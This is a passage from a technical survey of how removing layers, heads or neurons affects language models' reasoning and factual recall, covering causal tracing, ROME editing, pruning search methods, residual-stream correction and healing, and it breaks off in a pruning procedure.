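Removing one layer at a time separates the effect of a layer's position from the effect of how many layers are missing. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set the weights of each layer to zero in turn in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They tested the models on math with GSM8K and MATH500, and on factual recall with TriviaQA.

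Math depended on a few layers. Zeroing layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, lowered math accuracy by 60% to 80%, though Qwen still wrote fluent text without layer 23. The same layers were critical in versions of each model that had undergone instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or training on another model's reasoning. TriviaQA had no such critical layer, and the largest drops were 10% to 30%. Those figures apparently exclude the earliest layers, because both models stopped writing coherent text without them.

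A model that stored its facts across many layers would be expected to produce a flat map, so a flat map does not show that no layer stores facts. If 32 layers each held an equal share of the facts, deleting any one of them would lose about 3% of the answers, and the map would be nearly flat. If several layers held copies of the same fact, the map would be even flatter.

Answer length may also explain part of the gap between math and recall. Suppose removing a layer adds a 0.5% chance of a fatal error at each token. A two-token answer would avoid such an error 99% of the time, but a 200-token solution would avoid one only 37% of the time. A layer could then look like a "reasoning layer" merely because math answers are long. Length can't be the whole explanation, since other layers of Qwen are also used at every step of a long solution, and zeroing them did much less harm.

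*The Perplexity Trap*, a blog post from January 2026, illustrates how little perplexity can reveal about reasoning. It removes each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B in turn and measures perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems. The table gives some of the results, and the post's sequel, *When Less is More*, gives them all.

| Layer removed | Perplexity | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
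|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 48 |
| 0 | 10,198 | 0 |
| 11 | 16.1 | 22 |
| 15 | 17.2 | 11 |
| 18 | 18.1 | 10 |
| 28 | 17.3 | 59 |
| 31 | 60.0 | 2 |

Removing layer 11 raised perplexity less than removing any other layer, yet the model then solved fewer than half as many problems as before. Across all layers, the rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the change in accuracy was −0.08. The two measures agreed only at the extremes, where removing layer 0, 1 or 31 ruined both.

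With 100 problems per layer, differences of a few points are weak evidence. Even the 11-point gain from removing layer 28 could be chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +25, and it was the best result out of 32. The severe drops at layers 15 and 18 are more believable, since Nepal and colleagues found the same two layers critical in the same model.

### The same questions, scored in two ways

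Which layers are sensitive depends on how the model has to answer, even when the questions stay the same. Song and colleagues removed layers one at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU in two ways: by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, and by having the model write its answer.

When the test compared the probabilities of the answer choices, only removing the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. Both versions of the questions need the same facts, so where the model stores them can't explain the difference. This also weakens the case for placing knowledge in the shallow layers, because that case rests mostly on multiple-choice scores.

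Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that shallow parts of the model hold most of the knowledge and that reasoning relies on deeper ones. On HellaSwag, removing an early layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, while removing a middle or late one made almost no difference. Gromov and colleagues had found that any pruning lowered accuracy on the same benchmark. But they removed blocks of layers from a much larger model, and accuracy can hold steady when any single deep layer is removed yet fall when several are.

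On GSM8K, the most sensitive layers of Qwen3-8B included layers 6, 23 and 35, with drops of more than 50 points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the model's last layer, and removing the last layer tends to ruin performance on everything. Song and colleagues found a few attention heads in layer 35 whose individual removal lowered the score by about 60 points, and called them reasoning heads. But they tested those heads only on GSM8K, so the heads may be needed to produce any output, not just for reasoning.

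### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

Researchers can also misjudge which parts matter for reasoning by measuring the loss on the wrong tokens. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied this with four small models that write out their reasoning before answering. Mishra replaced each attention head's output with its average and measured the rise in loss, once on only the final answer's tokens and once on the reasoning tokens.

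Scores based on the final answer are almost useless, because the reasoning has usually stated the answer already and the model only needs to copy it. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the average loss on answer tokens was 0.00065, a probability of 99.9%. Removing the reasoning from the prompt raised the loss by 1.65, which lowered the probability to about 19%. Most heads made no difference to the copying, so one of the 336 heads accounted for 97% of the measured importance and the ranking of the rest was nearly arbitrary.

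Mishra then removed the heads with the lowest scores and tested the models on GSM8K. The last column of the table gives the accuracy lost by using answer-token scores instead of reasoning-token scores to choose which heads to remove.

| Model | Heads removed | Full model's accuracy (%) | Extra points lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40 of 336 | 63.0 | 27.6 (18.8 to 37.3) |
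| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44 of 336 | 74.0 | 32.2 (26.4 to 38.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 118 of 784 | 71.2 | −1.1 (−18.6 to 21.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 118 of 784 | 91.2 | 20.5 (−7.4 to 38.4) |

The effect is clear in the two smaller models. The larger models had only three runs each instead of five, and their results varied too much to show whether the effect occurs in them too.

Deleting the reasoning from the prompt and scoring the answer tokens didn't help. In the smaller models, this did about as badly as scoring the answer after the reasoning, with losses of 27.6 and 35.9 points. So the heads that help a model guess an answer directly are a poor guide to the heads it needs to work the answer out.

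The abstract's claim that perplexity "barely moves" doesn't fit all of the paper's results. In the first model in the table, the loss on reasoning tokens was 3.18 higher when Mishra chose heads by answer-token scores, so perplexity was about 24 times as high. Loss and accuracy gave opposite results only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the difference in accuracy was uncertain.

Two further results make it harder to locate reasoning in small parts of a network. The effect of removing a single MLP neuron was too small to measure reliably, and consistent rankings appeared only for groups of about 100 neurons. Removing a whole group raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, although the effects of removing its neurons one at a time added up to a fall in all 50. Mishra also tried to isolate neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for other text, but the neurons that mattered most for reasoning mostly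 mattered for other text too. Removing the top 1% of the neurons selected as specific to reasoning raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, while removing the top 1% by overall importance raised it by 0.70.

### What the middle layers do

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, propose a different division, in which the outer layers mainly preserve and move information and the middle layers transform it. They worked mostly with Qwen3-8B-Base. On ten GSM8K questions, they recorded the size of each attention head's output at every generated token and compared pairs of heads over time. They found that heads that carried information only in combination with others were most common in the middle layers, and took this combined information as a sign that the heads were composing something new.

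A second experiment tested whether the middle layers represent abstract rules. The researchers built sequences that followed the same pattern with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a classifier on one set of words to recognize the pattern from what a layer adds to the stream, then tested it on the other set. The classifier transferred best in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to recover.

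Skipping a middle layer also changed the later layers' contributions more than skipping an outer layer did. Zhang and colleagues removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT in different orders. Accuracy fell most when they removed the composing heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they started with the heads that mainly preserve information.

These results show that middle layers take part in reasoning, but they don't show that a model stores rules of arithmetic there. The comparison of head outputs covers ten questions and uses only the size of each output, which leaves out most of the information in it. The geometric measurements also need care because they conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that the vectors' intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers, whereas Baroni and colleagues found that it peaked there in tests on artificial sentences.

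### Knowledge by school subject

In *DART-ing Through the Drift*, Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) pruned 70% of the MLP neurons in one layer of LLaMA-3.2-3B at a time and measured the change in accuracy on individual MMLU subjects. Pruning an early layer usually lowered accuracy across subjects, while pruning a later layer often made no difference and sometimes raised it.

Pruning often improved performance on high school biology but consistently worsened it on high school world history. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that the model stores its knowledge of biology in a compact set of neurons and spreads its knowledge of history over many.

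Like Gromov and colleagues, they found that later layers are easier to remove, but they interpreted this in nearly the opposite way. Gromov and colleagues inferred that the early layers hold the knowledge, whereas this group inferred that the early layers handle basic features of language, such as word forms and grammar, and that the later layers hold knowledge about particular topics. If so, pruning a later layer does little harm because it mostly removes neurons for other topics. The sensitivity map fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right.

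How the neurons are chosen also supports the second account. The method keeps the neurons most active on the current text, which probably include the ones that hold facts about the subject under test. A later layer could therefore store the relevant facts in the 30% of neurons that are kept and still look redundant.

### Tracing a fact through the network

The best-known method for looking for facts directly is causal tracing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It damages the input and then restores one part of the model's original activations, whereas a removal test damages one part of the model itself.

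For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the method runs the model three times:

1. The clean run uses the normal prompt, and the model predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal vector.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle".
3. The restored run uses the same noise but puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

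The indirect effect of that vector is the amount of probability it brings back:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, noise only)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention parts' contributions recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

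From this they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

The proposal agrees with part of the pruning evidence. Layer 15 of 48 is about a third of the way through the model, so deleting a block of layers from the second half would leave it in place. But the proposal places factual recall in the middle MLPs, while the very first layers are the most sensitive in removal tests.

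### Editing a fact and finding a fact

Meng and colleagues tested the idea by changing facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's narrowing matrix W as a memory that returns a value when given a key. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀ k]

The key k is the MLP's hidden vector at the subject's last token, and the value v is an output that leads the model to predict "Paris". The matrix C records which hidden entries tend to be active together in Wikipedia text, and the formula includes it to change other memories as little as possible. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v.

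On 10,000 test facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. But a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the original fact was stored there. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, although it did worse on rephrased questions.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights, already knew. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers. They then edited the same fact with ROME at several depths and measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

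If edits work best where the fact is stored, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, where GPT-J is usually edited, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained.

| Factor | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing result | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

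Editing scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Scores this high left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the effect of layer choice probably comes from the poor results at layer 28. But the high scores also show that editing can write a fact into layers that tracing doesn't associate with it. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers 4 to 9 that editing methods usually change.

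The residual stream makes this less surprising. If an MLP in layer 5 adds information that points to Seattle, an edited MLP in layer 17 can add a stronger vector that points to Paris. The earlier weights may still store the old fact while the new one overrides it.

Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the correct answer anyway. Tracing results were related to editing success on this task, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor. They reject the assumption that causal tracing shows which layer to edit, though they don't reject it as a way to study how information moves through a model.

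Later work has continued to use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a two-layer model, found higher scores for the first MLP, and edited it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma-2-2B and edited layers 3 to 10, following the original work's convention. It also tried eight different ranges of layers on the same 1,000 facts. Comparing the edits directly is the better way to choose, since tracing results predict so little about editing.

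### When a part only passes information on

The mechanism proposed by Meng and colleagues also shows why removing a part can make a model fail on a question even if that part doesn't store the answer. Suppose ten middle MLPs each store the answers to a different 10 of 100 questions, and one later attention part copies every answer from the subject to the end of the prompt, where the model needs it. Removing the attention part would make the model fail on all 100 questions, although the answers are stored in the MLPs.

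| Part removed | Answers stored in it | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten MLPs | 10 | 10 |
| The later attention part | 0 | 100 |

By the removal test, the attention part is ten times as important as any MLP, although it stores none of the answers. Real models probably spread the copying over several layers, because Nepal and colleagues found no single middle or late layer whose removal destroyed factual recall.

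Song and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on key-value retrieval, where the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model has to return the value for a given key. The model doesn't need to have stored any of the pairs in its weights, yet removing one of its first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points. Those layers were essential for reading the prompt and finding the right entry, so their sensitivity on this task can't be evidence of stored facts.

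The massive activations described in the previous section are another example, because LLaMA-2-7B fails without them although they carry no information about the text. Single attention heads can be just as critical. When Mishra disabled one head of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.4% to 2.6%, but one head out of 336 is unlikely to contain the model's arithmetic. Mishra draws no conclusion from this test, partly because it didn't distinguish bad reasoning from a general breakdown in the output.

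One way to test whether a layer stores facts or moves information around is to put the needed fact in the prompt. Removing the layer should then do less harm if it stores facts, but about as much harm if it moves information. Song and colleagues ran a version of this test on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with and without supporting evidence. The evidence made LLaMA-3.1-8B more robust to the removal of almost any layer, with the largest gains for the middle and deeper layers. This suggests that those layers contribute to recall when the evidence is missing, which doesn't fit well with the conclusion that knowledge is concentrated in the shallow layers. The result isn't decisive, because evidence also makes the questions easier in general.

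A part can store knowledge even if removing it does no harm. If two layers hold the same fact, the model can lose either one and still answer correctly. Later layers can also compensate for the missing part, an effect called self-repair. Causal tracing is better suited to such cases, since restoring either copy could bring the answer back.

A model can also fail to produce a fact while all of its weights are in place. Tyagi and colleagues asked a model to write a paragraph about electric cars and then one about Italian food. After the 100th token, while it was still writing about cars, they disabled half of its MLP neurons, keeping those most active on the text so far. The model finished the first topic but then wrote only repeated headings about Italian food. It wrote a coherent paragraph about the food if they switched the neurons back on at token 400, but it didn't recover if they waited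 until token 500. Although the facts were still in the weights, the model was by then continuing a text made up largely of its own repeated headings. The test used a single prompt, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

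## Choosing which parts to prune

Someone pruning a model needs to know which parts the smaller model can do without, but not where the original model stores its knowledge. A sensitivity map can guide that choice by showing which parts to leave alone, how much to remove from each layer, or which layers to remove entirely.

### One map, three uses

Suppose a model has eight layers of 100 million weights each, and the goal is to remove 200 million weights, a quarter of the total. The second column of the table shows the results of deleting each layer on its own. The other columns show how much of each layer each plan removes.

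| Layer | Rise in perplexity without it | Protect layers 1 and 8 | Set a ratio for each layer | Delete two whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 2.5% | Keep |
| 2 | 2 | 33.3% | 25% | Keep |
| 3 | 1.25 | 33.3% | 40% | Tied with layer 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 33.3% | 50% | Delete |
| 5 | 1.25 | 33.3% | 40% | Tied with layer 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 33.3% | 25% | Keep |
| 7 | 4 | 33.3% | 12.5% | Keep |
| 8 | 10 | 0% | 5% | Keep |

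LoRAShear applies the protection plan to node groups instead of layers. The plan is simple but crude, since it prunes the same share of layer 7 as of layer 4, although layer 7 is four times as sensitive.

Setting a ratio for each layer avoids this. In the example, the ratio is 50% divided by the rise in perplexity, a rule chosen only because it makes the total come out right. Real methods often use other signals. Outlier Weighed Layerwise Sparsity (OWL), which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2023, prunes a layer less if it has many outliers, which are weights whose product with their inputs is far above the layer's average. According to *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, unequal ratios are now the standard approach, but methods based on activation outliers or weight spectra mostly measure each layer by itself and neglect how well later layers compensate. A removal test includes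 that compensation because it measures the final output. The benefit also depends on how much is pruned, and in the tests by Gao and colleagues, unequal ratios made almost no difference at 20%.

Both plans remove only part of a layer, so the map they rely on should come from partial cuts of about the planned size. A model can still work after losing part of its first layer, although deleting the whole layer would ruin it.

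Deleting whole layers gives the most direct gain in speed. In the example, layer 4 is the first to delete, but the map can't show whether layer 3 or layer 5 should go with it, because both pairs have a predicted rise of 2.25. The actual rises could be quite different.

### Why the scores of single layers don't add up

Let Δ(S) be the rise in loss after deleting a set of layers S. In general, Δ(S) is not the sum of the rises from deleting each layer in S alone. To see why, suppose layer A comes just before layer B and x is the residual stream that enters A. The table gives the change in the stream just after B.

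| Deleted | Change in the stream after B |
|---|---|
| A only | −A(x) − B(x + A(x)) + B(x) |
| B only | −B(x + A(x)) |
| A and B | −A(x) − B(x + A(x)) |

The change from deleting both A and B differs from the sum of the first two rows by B(x + A(x)) − B(x), the part of B's output that depends on A. The changes add up only if B outputs the same vector with or without A. Even then, the later layers and softmax could respond to the combined change in ways that can't be predicted from the separate tests.

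Perplexity is a further complication because it is the exponential of the loss. Two deletions that each raise the loss by 0.2 raise perplexity by 22% each but by 49% together, even if the losses add exactly. This effect explains only a small part of the gap that Garcia found on GPT-2 Medium. Compounding the three separate rises instead of adding them gives 18.0%, well below the measured 22.3%.

Whole sets of layers can be tested together, but there are 3.4 million ways to delete 7 layers out of 32. At 17 seconds per test, roughly the speed of the experiments described next, trying them all would take nearly two years. Researchers have therefore developed many search methods that test only a small number of sets.

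### Calibration and search in three models

*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the search method matters more than the calibration setup, meaning the data and the score used to judge a set of layers. The study removed seven or nine layers from LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without healing. One setup chose layers by perplexity on C4 web text. The other used commonsense questions and scored how strongly the model favored the right answer (the task likelihood margin). Each setup used 64 samples.

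They ran seven searches under both setups:

- One-shot pruning scores each layer once and deletes the lowest-scoring ones together.
- Greedy pruning deletes one layer, rescores the rest and repeats.
- Beam search works like greedy pruning but keeps the five best partial sets at each step.
- A genetic algorithm combines and mutates 16 sets over 10 generations.
- Bayesian optimization runs 200 trials, using the results so far to choose the next set.
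- Constrained binary optimization treats each layer as a switch that is on or off and solves for the best combination.
- Fast-block-select starts from a set and refines it step by step.

The table shows the results with seven layers removed. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the seven searches. Perplexity is averaged over three texts, and accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

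| Model | Layers chosen by | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Full model | 10.2 | 74.6 |
| | Perplexity | 19.4 to 22.6 | 55.5 to 58.2 |
| | Answer margin | 24.8 to 278 | 57.6 to 60.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Full model | 10.3 | 75.9 |
| | Perplexity | 19.6 to 21.0 | 57.1 to 60.3 |
| | Answer margin | 166 to 1,370 | 57.7 to 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Full model | 15.6 | 74.1 |
| | Perplexity | 22.9 to 53.4 | 56.1 to 62.4 |
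| | Answer margin | 162 to 11,033 | 55.4 to 61.0 |

The layers removed depended on the setup. Choosing by perplexity removed a run of neighboring layers from the middle to late part of the model, while choosing by answer margin removed layers that were more spread out. The setup also affected perplexity far more than the search method did. In the most extreme case, where one-shot pruning removed nine layers from Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 32 under one setup and 54,071 under the other.

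When the aim was low perplexity, elaborate searches gained little over one-shot pruning. Removing seven layers from LLaMA-3-8B by one-shot pruning raised its perplexity on C4 from 8.31 to 16.71, and the other six searches gave perplexities between 16.70 and 19.47. On the LLaMA models, the searches also tended to select similar layers. Overlap between two searches is the number of layers both chose divided by the number either chose, and it averaged 0.63. Two sets of seven layers that share five have an overlap of 0.56. On Qwen3-8B, the average overlap was only 0.36.

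A more intensive search for layers to prune can overfit the calibration text. With nine layers removed from LLaMA-3.1-8B, greedy pruning had a lower perplexity than one-shot pruning on C4, the text used to choose the layers (21.7 against 22.7). On LAMBADA, a set of passages from fiction, its perplexity was higher (93.3 against 41.0).

Averaged over the seven searches, calibrating on commonsense questions changed accuracy by −1.1 to +2.6 points, depending on the model and the number of layers removed, with an average gain of 1.0 point. That gain is small given that the six benchmarks test much the same commonsense skills. The choice of search shifted accuracy by up to 7.5 points and the choice of setup by up to 5.8, so Kim and colleagues claim that calibration dominates only for perplexity and for which layers are selected.

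But searching didn't improve accuracy reliably enough to justify the extra time. On LLaMA-3-8B, one-shot pruning by answer margin took 551 seconds and reached 58.0% accuracy. Bayesian optimization reached 60.9% in 4,233 seconds, while the genetic algorithm took 3,544 seconds and did slightly worse than one-shot pruning. On LLaMA-3.1-8B with seven layers removed, one-shot pruning tied for the best accuracy.

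Low perplexity was a poor guide to accuracy. For each model and number of removed layers, Kim and colleagues ranked the seven pruned models by perplexity and by accuracy. When they chose which layers to remove by perplexity, the correlation between the rankings was negative in five of six cases, with a median of −0.27, so models with lower perplexity tended to be slightly less accurate. When they chose layers by answer margin, the correlation was positive in all six cases, with a median of 0.55. Those models differed enormously in perplexity, so perplexity could separate the badly damaged ones from the rest. The correlations are rough because each ranking has only seven models.

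The two setups differ in both the data and the score, so the experiment can't show which one caused their results to differ. Each search also used only one random seed. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, the conference version of the study, suggests there may be no universal ranking of layers. The evidence supports this well for the middle of the ranking, but removal tests give more consistent results at the top, since deleting the first layer ruins nearly every model.

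### Correcting the size of the residual stream

Deleting a layer does damage partly because the next layer receives a smaller residual stream than it did in training. This damage is separate from the loss of what the deleted layer computes. *Prune & Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of the residual stream before and after each layer of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Every layer made the stream larger, and one early layer increased it by more than 70%.

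After a layer is deleted, the next layer still writes a vector of about the same size because it normalizes its input. Suppose the deleted layer would have raised the stream's size from 10 to 12, and the next layer adds a vector of size 3. That vector is now 30% of the size of the stream it joins, instead of 25%. All later layers therefore have too much weight compared with the earlier ones.

The remedy is to multiply the stream by the missing factor, which is 1.2 in this example. Chen and colleagues estimate it from calibration text:

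α = average over channels k of [sum of |x_k(l+1)| / sum of |x_k(l)|]

Here l is the deleted layer, x_k is the stream's value in channel k, and the sums run over tokens. Multiplying the stream by α while the model runs would take extra computation, so the method builds α into the weights. It multiplies the embedding matrix by α and, in every layer before the deleted one, also multiplies the attention output matrix and the MLP's narrowing matrix. Normalization cancels the scaling of those layers' inputs, so each layer's output is α times what it was. The stream that reaches the gap is therefore also exactly α times what it was, and the method needs no training.

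The table shows the average perplexity of LLaMA-3-8B on three texts after they deleted seven layers chosen by Block Influence, the cosine score.

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full model | 8.5 |
| Delete seven layers at once | 58.4 |
| Rescore after each deletion | 38.4 |
| Delete at once and correct the size | 37.4 |
| Correct the size and rescore after each deletion | 27.2 |

The correction and the rescoring help about equally, and using both helps more than using either alone. This may be partly because earlier deletions distort the scores from an uncorrected model.

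The gain in accuracy is smaller. Using both steps raised the pruned model's average on nine question-answering benchmarks from 61.5% to 64.4%, against 73.4% for the unpruned model. In one case on Qwen3-8B, using both steps lowered the average from plain pruning's 66.8% to 64.8%. The 66.8% may be too high, because it includes a score of 76.1% on HellaSwag, above the unpruned model's 74.9% and more than 10 points above most other pruned versions.

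A single number can restore the size of the stream but not the information that the deleted layer added. Chen and colleagues tested only perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy, so it is unknown how much the correction helps a model write long answers.

### Cutting the final layers

The last layer usually appears essential in removal tests, yet one of the best-performing pruning methods deletes it. In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) remove a model's final layers, then retrain the unembedding matrix (the "head") and the last three remaining layers. They report that this beats existing pruning methods by 5.6% to 17.3% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 4.3% to 9.6% on Llama-3-70B.

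In the study's preprint, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) show where the gains come from. They delete the last eight of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers, then heal the model by fine-tuning it on about 50,000 instructions with example answers. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Retrained after cutting eight layers | Weights trained | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
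| LoRA adapters in all layers | 16 million | 52.7 |
| Head only | 525 million | 56.0 |
| Head and last layer | 743 million | 57.3 |
| Head and last three layers | 1,180 million | 58.1 |
| Full model, no pruning | None | 63.0 |

The results for the head help to reconcile this recipe with the sensitivity maps. A removal test keeps the head that was trained on the original last layer's output, so deleting that layer gives the head a vector in a form it was not trained on. Much of the original last layer's sensitivity probably came from this mismatch, because retraining lets the head and the new last layers adapt to each other. The preprint does not give scores for the cut model before retraining, so the exact size of the effect is unknown. Gromov and colleagues, who cut deep layers but kept the last one, used much lighter healing.

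On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cutting the final layers scored 5.0 points higher on average across eight benchmarks than choosing layers by perplexity, with LoRA healing in both cases. The whole lead came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU, where the perplexity method scored close to chance. On the other six benchmarks, the perplexity method was ahead by 2.9 points on average.

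*Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) notes that the last layer may be essential for generating text, but not for other tasks that use the model's internal vectors. Tests of generated text are therefore the most likely to show the harm from removing it.

Such tests give mixed results. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, cut the last two layers from two models and healed them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93% of its score for summarizing news articles, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 4%. A version of Llama that had lost its last eight layers kept 64% after healing on different data, so the collapse was avoidable. Still, the collapse shows that a model can recover on multiple-choice tests and fail at writing.

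### Math, code and summaries with one layer missing

Shrestha and colleagues also deleted one layer at a time from the same two models and from Mistral-7B-Instruct. They tested math with GSM8K, code with HumanEval+ (which asks for short Python functions) and summarization with XSUM. Deleting certain layers sharply lowered math and code scores, and the depth of those layers varied by model. Summarization scores changed little unless a deletion damaged the model's writing in general. Some layers looked dispensable on all the tests, including early ones in Qwen and a few deeper ones in Llama.

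Shrestha and colleagues measured repetition in the pruned models' output and found that it explains only some of the drops in score. Near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama, the text stayed mostly fluent. Removing layer 24 of Mistral made the model ramble on after giving a valid answer, but its scores did not fall.

The fluent models made more basic mistakes. In one problem, a pruned model set up the calculation correctly and then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364, when the answer is 192. To test arithmetic without long answers, the researchers gave the models 200 prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing certain middle layers of Llama still caused large drops in accuracy, which can't come from errors that build up over a long solution.

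Performance on code dropped similarly. Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to close brackets correctly. Nepal and colleagues had found the same layer critical for math, but the two studies share several authors, so their findings aren't fully independent.

The researchers then removed seven layers from Qwen, chosen by Block Influence, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the full model's answers to recover lost performance. The table gives accuracy in percent.

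| Test | Full model | Pruned | Pruned and healed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first token of the answer | 96 | 37 | 74 |
| Arithmetic, written answer | 80 | 22 | 59 |
| Choosing the missing closing bracket | 85 | 40 | 49.5 |

Most of the healed model's added failures at math are errors of reasoning rather than arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues sorted 100 wrong GSM8K answers from each model and found that pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, while reasoning errors stayed at about two thirds. The healed model gets about 71% of problems wrong, against 11% for the original, so per 1,000 problems, reasoning errors rose from about 70 to 470 and pure calculation errors from about 15 to 160.

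### How much healing restores

Healing restored multiple-choice scores much better than scores on written answers. After losing eight layers chosen by Block Influence and being healed on the full model's answers to general prompts, Llama kept 90% of its multiple-choice accuracy but only 63% of its scores on four tests of math, code and summarization.

To give the pruned models a better chance to recover, the researchers retrained all their weights on GSM8K's training problems, using eight answers from the full model for each problem. The table compares the best accuracy during that training with the accuracy after the lighter healing on general prompts.

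| Model | Full model | Retrained on GSM8K | Healed on general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.3 | 51.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4 | 65.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 46.1 | 11.3 | 18.2 |

Llama's score rose from 0.9% right after pruning to 51.5%, but the model can recover more. The general prompts did better for both Llama and Mistral. Mistral's poor result also has a simpler explanation, since only 43% of the answers it trained on were correct.

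With about ten times as much training data, the pruned Qwen model kept 54% of its GSM8K score instead of 33%, but its average over the four tests rose only from 47% to 48%. It also improved on HumanEval+ but got worse at summarization and at MBPP+, a second code test. Minitron, a public model that lost half of its layers and then trained on about 94 billion tokens, solved 23.9% of GSM8K problems after similar healing. Its developers reported better results after further stages of training, so this score isn't a measure of what large-scale retraining can achieve.

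Removing fewer layers is a surer way to keep these abilities. The table shows the trade-off for Llama with Block Influence and healing.

| Layers removed | Speed compared with the full model | Share of math, code and summary scores kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.13 times | 80% |
| 6 | 1.23 times | 70% |
| 8 | 1.30 times | 63% |

### Confidence and explanations

A pruned model can also become less trustworthy while its accuracy holds steady. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention parts from five models with 4 to 8 billion weights and tested the models on eight datasets. Removing eight parts usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 points.

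Pruning made confidence calibration worse in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset tested, sometimes with little change in accuracy. A model is well calibrated in this sense, which is unrelated to calibration data, if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct.

They also tested explanations that rank the words of a prompt by their influence on the answer. If the ranking is faithful, deleting the top words should make the model much less confident. Removing eight attention parts from Llama-2-7B hardly changed its accuracy on BoolQ (77.7% before and 76.5% after), but the drop in confidence from deleting the top words shrank from 0.28 to 0.11. Explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 comparisons. Tropeano and colleagues point out that part of this may be an artifact, because a model that starts out less confident has less confidence to lose.

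They recommend monitoring both properties during pruning and using them to decide when to stop. This matters most where people act on a model's stated confidence, as in medicine.

### A procedure for pruning

The order below puts the cheap tests first, so that the expensive ones have fewer layers to cover.

1. List the tasks that the pruned model will have to do, and score the full model on them. If the model will write answers in use, make it write them in the test. Set aside some questions from each task for the end. This step misses any ability that nobody thought to list.

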